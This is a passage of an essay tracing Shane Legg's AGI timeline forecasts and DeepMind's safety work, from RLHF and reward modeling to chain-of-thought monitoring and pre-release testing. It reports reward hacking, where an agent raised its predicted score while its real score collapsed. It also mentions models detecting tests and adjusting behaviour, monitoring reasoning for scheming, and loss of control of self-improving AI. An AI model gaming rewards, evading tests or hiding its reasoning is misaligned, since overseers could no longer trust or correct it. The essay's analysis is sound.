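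He gave no median or range that time, but his two numbers are enough to calculate them. The following working is not Legg's, and it assumes that the curve starts at the beginning of 2012. The mean is then 16 years away and the mode 13. For a log-normal distribution with parameters $\mu$ and $\sigma$,

$$\text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}, \qquad \text{mode} = e^{\mu - \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu}$$

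Dividing the mean by the mode gets rid of $\mu$:

$$\frac{16}{13} = e^{3\sigma^2/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{16}{13} \approx 0.138, \qquad \sigma \approx 0.37$$

The median is $13 \times e^{0.138} \approx 14.9$ years, or about 2027. Dividing and multiplying the median by $e^{1.645\sigma} \approx 1.84$ gives a 90% range of 8.1 to 27.5 years, or about 2020 to 2039.

That range is later than the 2018 to 2036 he gave in 2009, mostly because the calculation leaves 5% in each tail. The shortest range containing 90% of the same curve is about 2019 to 2037, which nearly matches his. If the curve starts in 1999, when he first made the prediction, the median is still about 2027, but the 90% range runs from about 2017 to the early 2040s.

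Earlier in 2011, Legg had given a different forecast in an interview for the forum LessWrong. Asked for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. This made 2028 his median, whereas in the blog posts it was his mean. He gave the same median in 2023, when he told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

The table also includes a 2011 survey of 35 people at an Oxford conference on the impacts of AGI, taken from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*.

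| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 attendees, 2009 (Turing test) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Legg's interview, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Legg's post of December 2011 (calculated) | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |

Legg's two medians are only a year apart, but the tails differ greatly. The curve in the post gives less than a 1% chance that AGI arrives after 2050, while the interview gives 10%. The interview numbers roughly fit a log-normal too, but with a $\sigma$ of about 0.67, nearly twice that of the post's curve. They are also much easier to defend against Shulman's objection. Legg doesn't seem to have noticed the mismatch, since he called his forecast unchanged that December.

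The median of the December 2011 curve falls at the end of 2026, so about half of its probability is still in the future. A single outcome would be only weak evidence of whether the percentages were right. Legg also predicted in 2009 that when human-level AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

### The proto-AGI that was due by 2019

In the December 2011 post, Legg added a prediction that is easier to check. He expected to see an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. This system would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

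The deadline passed at the end of 2019 without one. Researchers had separate learned systems for recognising images and speech, controlling robots and producing text, but no well-known system combined them all.

The closest match was DeepMind's Gato in 2022, a single network that could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It didn't process sound, and it generally needed further training to handle a new task. So Legg's forecast was off by more than two years, and by longer if the system had to meet every item on his list. One reader later argued that somebody could have built a qualifying system in 2019 with a serious effort, which may be true, but Legg had predicted that he would see one.

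In the 2011 interview he named a harder milestone, a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceives and transfer its understanding between games. Once that happened, he said, "we'll be getting close". Gato could play a wide range of games, but its developers reported a lack of transfer when they tried it on a new Atari game.

### The Halloween Scenario

Legg had already described what he feared in a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. According to Wood, the last of the 43 slides was "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario". The scenario assumed that by then petaflop desktop computers ($10^{15}$ operations a second) would be widely available, and that researchers would have powerful algorithms like deep belief networks and understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well.

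Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and so gain access to the supercomputers of the day, about a thousand times faster than their desktops. An almost human-level program could suddenly get a thousand times more computing power without anyone having a new idea. Wood thought superintelligence might then appear abruptly, with completely unpredictable results. According to the slide, "there will be no practical theory of Friendly AI" by the early 2020s.

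Legg was right about that last part, as the sudden jump didn't happen. His scenario depended on the important discoveries being made on small machines first. By the early 2020s, though, the leading developers were training their models on large clusters from the start and making them bigger in stages, so they had some warning of what each increase would bring.

Wood thought it would be very hard to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, because the work was going on independently in so many places. Wood also thought it would be reckless to assume that AGI would take longer. A commenter, Dirk Bruere, added that people could probably create Friendly AI only after they understood AGI, which might be too late. Legg had said much the same to Yudkowsky in 2008. In the 2011 interview, he called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", though he thought some theoretical questions were worth studying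 early.

The interview also contains his only numbers for the danger. The interviewer asked how likely it was that badly done AI would cause human extinction. Legg said it depended on the timescale, and for extinction within about a year of human-level AI he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that the AI had been built badly, so the overall probability of extinction would also depend on how likely that was. He thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, since a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently".

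As in the Halloween Scenario, Legg expected people to take the first step beyond human level. The team that understood the machine would scale it up, and after that it would probably start improving itself. He didn't know how fast that would go. It "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even ideal algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

Despite this uncertainty, he ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He wanted much more money spent on reducing the risk but thought the bigger problem was cultural, because the subject would stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AGI could arrive in their lifetimes. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and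 start an arms race.

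## What carried over into DeepMind, 2010 to 2026

In 2010, Legg co-founded DeepMind, an AGI team in London, with Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, and Suleyman, a social entrepreneur. A year earlier, Legg had proposed funding several AGI teams at once.

Some of DeepMind's first funding came through the people Legg had been arguing with. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at Thiel's San Francisco house in 2010, and that Thiel's firm then invested in the company. Thiel was a major donor to SIAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave to SIAI, was another early investor.

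The connection to SIAI's circle is therefore solid, but the connection to the blog is weaker. "Funding safe AGI" proposed a parent organisation that would back rival teams and drop the slow ones, whereas DeepMind was one ordinary startup. They share the idea of getting a group that worries about safety to the front of the field and working on general safety questions in the meantime. In 2023 Patel suggested to Legg that his old posts gave speeding up safety as the motive for DeepMind. Legg didn't dispute this and said he had worried about AGI safety since well before the company existed. He didn't mention the funding plan, so the plan and the company are linked only by resemblance.

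The safety work started slowly. Legg told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that the man, who had already published on AGI safety, would only do it part-time because he feared that giving up capabilities research would hurt his career.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for £400 million, according to British newspapers. The founders got Google to agree to an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that a separate legal agreement gave the board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. Google didn't name the board's members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected DeepMind's long campaign for a more independent legal structure. In 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build weapons. Outsiders have never been able to check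 whether anyone follows the 2014 terms, so it's hard to know how much they still matter.

### Learning a goal from pairs of clips

In 2006 Legg had objected that nobody could write a specification for "Friendly". DeepMind's researchers tried to do without one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) showed how an agent can learn a goal that nobody has written down. The paper was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, and Legg was one of its six authors.

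The agent starts out knowing nothing about the task. A program cuts recordings of its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the program throws the pair away. A neural network called the reward model then learns to put a number on each moment of behaviour, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. If the two clips have predicted totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is

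$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With totals of 2 and 1, that comes to about 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match their choices. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so one careless click couldn't distort the model too much.

Meanwhile, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as its reward. As it improves, its new kinds of behaviour become new clips, and people's answers update the reward model again. To save people effort, the program trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This crude method did worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random.

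The researchers hid the real reward from the agent and used it only to measure performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. At the racing game Enduro, it beat a comparable agent trained on the real reward, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gave points only after the agent had passed it.

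People spent between half an hour and five hours on each task and judged less than 1% of what the agent did. For an Atari game, about five hours of labelling would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

In the most striking result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, after 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but nobody on the team knew how to write a reward function for one.

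This answers Legg's objection, at least for backflips, because people don't have to define what they want if they can recognise it. But the reward model is itself a definition, made up of thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret, and it is accurate only where people's answers have made it accurate. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured just half of Pong, and the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on and on.

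The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

### A lower standard than proof

A year later, Legg and five co-authors turned the method into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018). They asked how to create agents that behave as their users intend. They assumed that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it.

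The second assumption may not hold when the result is too complicated to judge. For these cases, Leike and colleagues proposed training simpler agents first to help with the judging. If you want an agent to write a fantasy novel, reading every draft takes far too long, so you train other agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, and use their reports to judge the novel. Those helpers can be trained with helpers of their own. Leike and colleagues compare this to a proof by induction, since if the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps people align the next, the whole chain is aligned.

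That holds only if mistakes don't grow from one agent to the next, which Leike and colleagues listed as an open question. They hoped training could reduce the errors, for instance by having agents look for each other's mistakes. The same problem of compounding errors had led SIAI to want proofs.

They wrote openly that total trust in a system is "impossible" but "also not necessary", and that it would be enough to be confident that new systems are more aligned than the current ones. This standard is sensible for replacing one product with another but worrying for superhuman AI. A weak system with slightly wrong goals does little harm because it is weak, but a much stronger one could be better aligned and still be far more dangerous.

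"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" still lists formal proof as one of five ways to build trust, along with design choices, testing, interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and theoretical guarantees. Researchers had recently verified properties of networks with over a million parameters, so the idea was plausible. Legg and his co-authors wrote that the specification could come from a learned model, but acknowledged that the proof would then be only as good as that model. Wei Dai had made nearly the same point about provable safety years before.

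Researchers had good evidence that learned reward models can be wrong in ways that matter. In one Atari experiment, they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted score climbed while its real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model scored too highly. Leike and colleagues said this kind of gaming was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They also left out whose preferences an agent should follow, a large part of what Yudkowsky and Goertzel had been trying to settle.

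One of their requirements addresses a gap in Legg's 2009 plan, which hadn't explained how a leading team could slow down for safety without losing its lead. They wanted aligned agents to cost no more and perform no worse than other agents, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones. If that were possible, a safety-minded team could stay ahead. But that's doubtful, because a check that finds a problem inevitably takes time.

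By 2023 Legg doubted that feedback training was enough. He told Patel that it was like poking a very complicated system "in a whole lot of points", or trying to train yourself out of a bad habit. He also thought that trying to contain a highly capable system was probably a losing strategy. He wanted AI that works through its options step by step, predicts what each would lead to and assesses them ethically, while people check the reasoning. Patel objected that a model that has read Mao also understands Maoist ethics, and asked how anyone would make sure it followed the right ethics. Legg replied that "we have to check it as it's doing it."

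In April 2025 Legg and a large group of colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes two lines of defence against an AI with the wrong goals. Developers first try to train the model to have the right goals, using AI to help people oversee AI. Then they assume that this may have failed and treat the model like an employee they can't fully trust, monitoring it and limiting its access. DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework also lists dangerous capability levels. Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

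A safety case can include a proof but usually rests on tests, which cover only the situations somebody thought of. A model can also pass them by detecting that it is being tested and adjusting its behavior. SIAI wanted a proof because it would cover every situation within its assumptions, but no one can yet state the theorem to be proved. People can at least apply Google DeepMind's approach to existing systems.

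The 2025 plan also assumes that AI won't make large sudden jumps in ability, so that developers can learn from each model before the next. Legg's Halloween Scenario of 2009 described such a jump, and if he was right then, the plan he co-wrote in 2025 doesn't work.

Checking a model's reasoning has a weakness too, because it works only if the model writes its reasoning down. In September 2026 Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with Legg as managing editor. One of its first essays, by the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, is about keeping written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Shah and Dragan found a worrying decline in the transparency of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and warned that competition could weaken companies' reasons to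 fix it.

*Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports a proposal to limit how much step-by-step computation a model may do without leaving a readable trace. The alternative is to require developers to show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor. Either rule would help, but the safeguard Legg relied on in 2023 now depends on his competitors' cooperation or a regulator.

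### Still 50% by 2028

Legg's forecast has barely changed. In October 2023 he told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He gave the same odds for "minimal AGI" in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an interview with Hannah Fry released that December. In September 2026 he gave the Financial Times the same forecast, according to 凤凰网科技.

Legg's "minimal AGI" is practically the same as what he called AGI in 2023, a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He has added a higher level, full AGI, which covers everything human minds can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He expects full AGI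 three to six years after minimal AGI, so between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028.

It is harder to tell whether he was also forecasting this in 2009, since "roughly human level AGI" could mean either, though "roughly" suggests the lower bar. Legg and others at Google DeepMind sometimes use "AGI" alone to mean something more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the institute's launch essay, which Legg wrote with Hassabis and Google's James Manyika, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The right test of Legg's forecast in 2029 will be minimal AGI, not that definition.

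All of these definitions use people as the standard, a retreat from the universal intelligence measure in his doctoral work. Legg told Patel that nobody had settled which programming language that measure should use. He now thinks the natural choice is one that favours the kind of world people live in, because we know human intelligence exists and how much it can change the world.

Another part of the thesis has held up much better. In Hutter's theory, a good enough predictor provides most of what a general agent needs, and search and a reward signal provide the rest. Legg thinks large language models support this, since they predict sequences extremely well and developers are now building agents on top of them.

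He has also described a test for minimal AGI. The AI must first pass a broad set of tasks that people can typically do. A team with full access to the system then spends months looking for an ordinary cognitive task it fails, and the AI passes if they can't find one. This test is much better than anything in the 2009 post, which left readers to decide what would count.

By this standard, AGI had not arrived in September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman announced the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang agreed. Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to say so, and that he didn't think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI when it came. He now disputes a claim that it has arrived, but he does so using a published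 test that could prove him wrong.

A steady 50% looks like consistency, but it isn't quite. Every year that passes without AGI should lower the chance that it arrives by a fixed date, unless something else has changed. The curve fitted to Legg's December 2011 forecast shows by how much. Let $F(t)$ be the chance that the curve gives to AGI arriving within $t$ years of the start of 2012. If there is still no AGI at the start of 2026, 14 years in, the chance that it comes by the end of 2028 is

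$$\frac{F(17) - F(14)}{1 - F(14)} = \frac{0.636 - 0.431}{1 - 0.431} \approx 36\%$$

The same calculation gives about 51% for October 2023, almost exactly what Legg told Patel, but only about 30% by mid-September 2026. It takes "by 2028" to include the whole year, as Legg seemed to when he joked that people would tell him in 2029 that he'd been wrong. The wider forecast from his 2011 interview would give a chance of a little under 20% at the start of 2026.

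Legg's forecast has in effect changed since 2023. Either he now expects faster progress, or his definition has become easier to meet. The definition hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so he more likely changed his view, which would be reasonable given how much AI improved in those years. But 50% is a round number, and he may not have recalculated it.

Legg's forecast of full AGI in the early 2030s falls well between two forecasts from November 2026. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher bar than Legg's minimal AGI, and an earlier date than his. The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a 27 November debate that Patel published.

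### Whether building first made things safer

In 2008 Legg argued, against Yudkowsky, for making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, since somebody was going to build one anyway. When Patel asked him in 2023 whether DeepMind had sped up safety or capabilities more, Legg said it was hard to judge, then conceded, "I think we have accelerated capabilities".

Legg had some defence, since DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that drew a lot of investment into the field. Good ideas also tend to occur to several groups at about the same time, so most of the progress would have come before long anyway. DeepMind had a safety group from early on and published its work. It also talked openly about AGI when it was still a fringe term, which he thought had made the subject more respectable.

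This is plausible about individual discoveries, but it leaves out DeepMind's effect on everyone else's plans. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to do it first. This was Legg's argument from 2008, with Google as the rival. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December, and in 2021 a group of OpenAI staff who were worried about safety left to start Anthropic.

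Legg's argument treated the number of competitors as fixed. If a careful team's success persuades other people to start teams, being first gives it less time than it seemed to, and some of the newcomers will also believe that they are the careful ones. Shulman had warned about that bias in 2008. Legg himself had feared in 2011 that large companies might panic and start an arms race, although he expected them to do it in secret.

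None of this proves that the world would be safer without DeepMind. Computing power was getting cheaper regardless, and the first big AGI company might have had no safety group. That is still the best reply to the charge, though it can't be tested. When the institute opened, Manyika said that the only race Google wanted to be in was the race to get the technology right, but a company racing to be first would say the same.

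The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) reported that a succession of former staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said these companies don't take safety seriously enough and can't be trusted. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, went further and urged safety-minded staff to quit, in a post on his site called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

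Bengio's advice is the opposite of Legg's strategy. If the careful people leave, the companies may well carry on, and fewer of the people doing reviews and monitoring will be willing to hold up a release. If they stay, they lend the companies credibility and often do work that makes the models more useful. Whether staying does more good than harm depends on whether safety staff can stop anything. A safety team has a good case for staying if it has delayed a major release, but not if it has only written reports about releases.

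Legg has moved somewhat towards supporting a slowdown. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that capabilities must not get ahead of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed that companies slow their releases of frontier models without pausing development, and Legg called the proposal "worth considering", according to Constantin.

Hassabis made a more detailed proposal in one of the institute's essays. As Сизов describes it, companies would voluntarily give their most advanced models to an American-led standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would develop tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of release in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the leading developers might slow down together.

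That would take some pressure off a careful company, because its rivals would face the same tests. But the tests come when a model is ready for release, and the dangers the institute's directors describe include losing control of AI that improves itself. A company could use such a model internally for months before anyone outside could test it.
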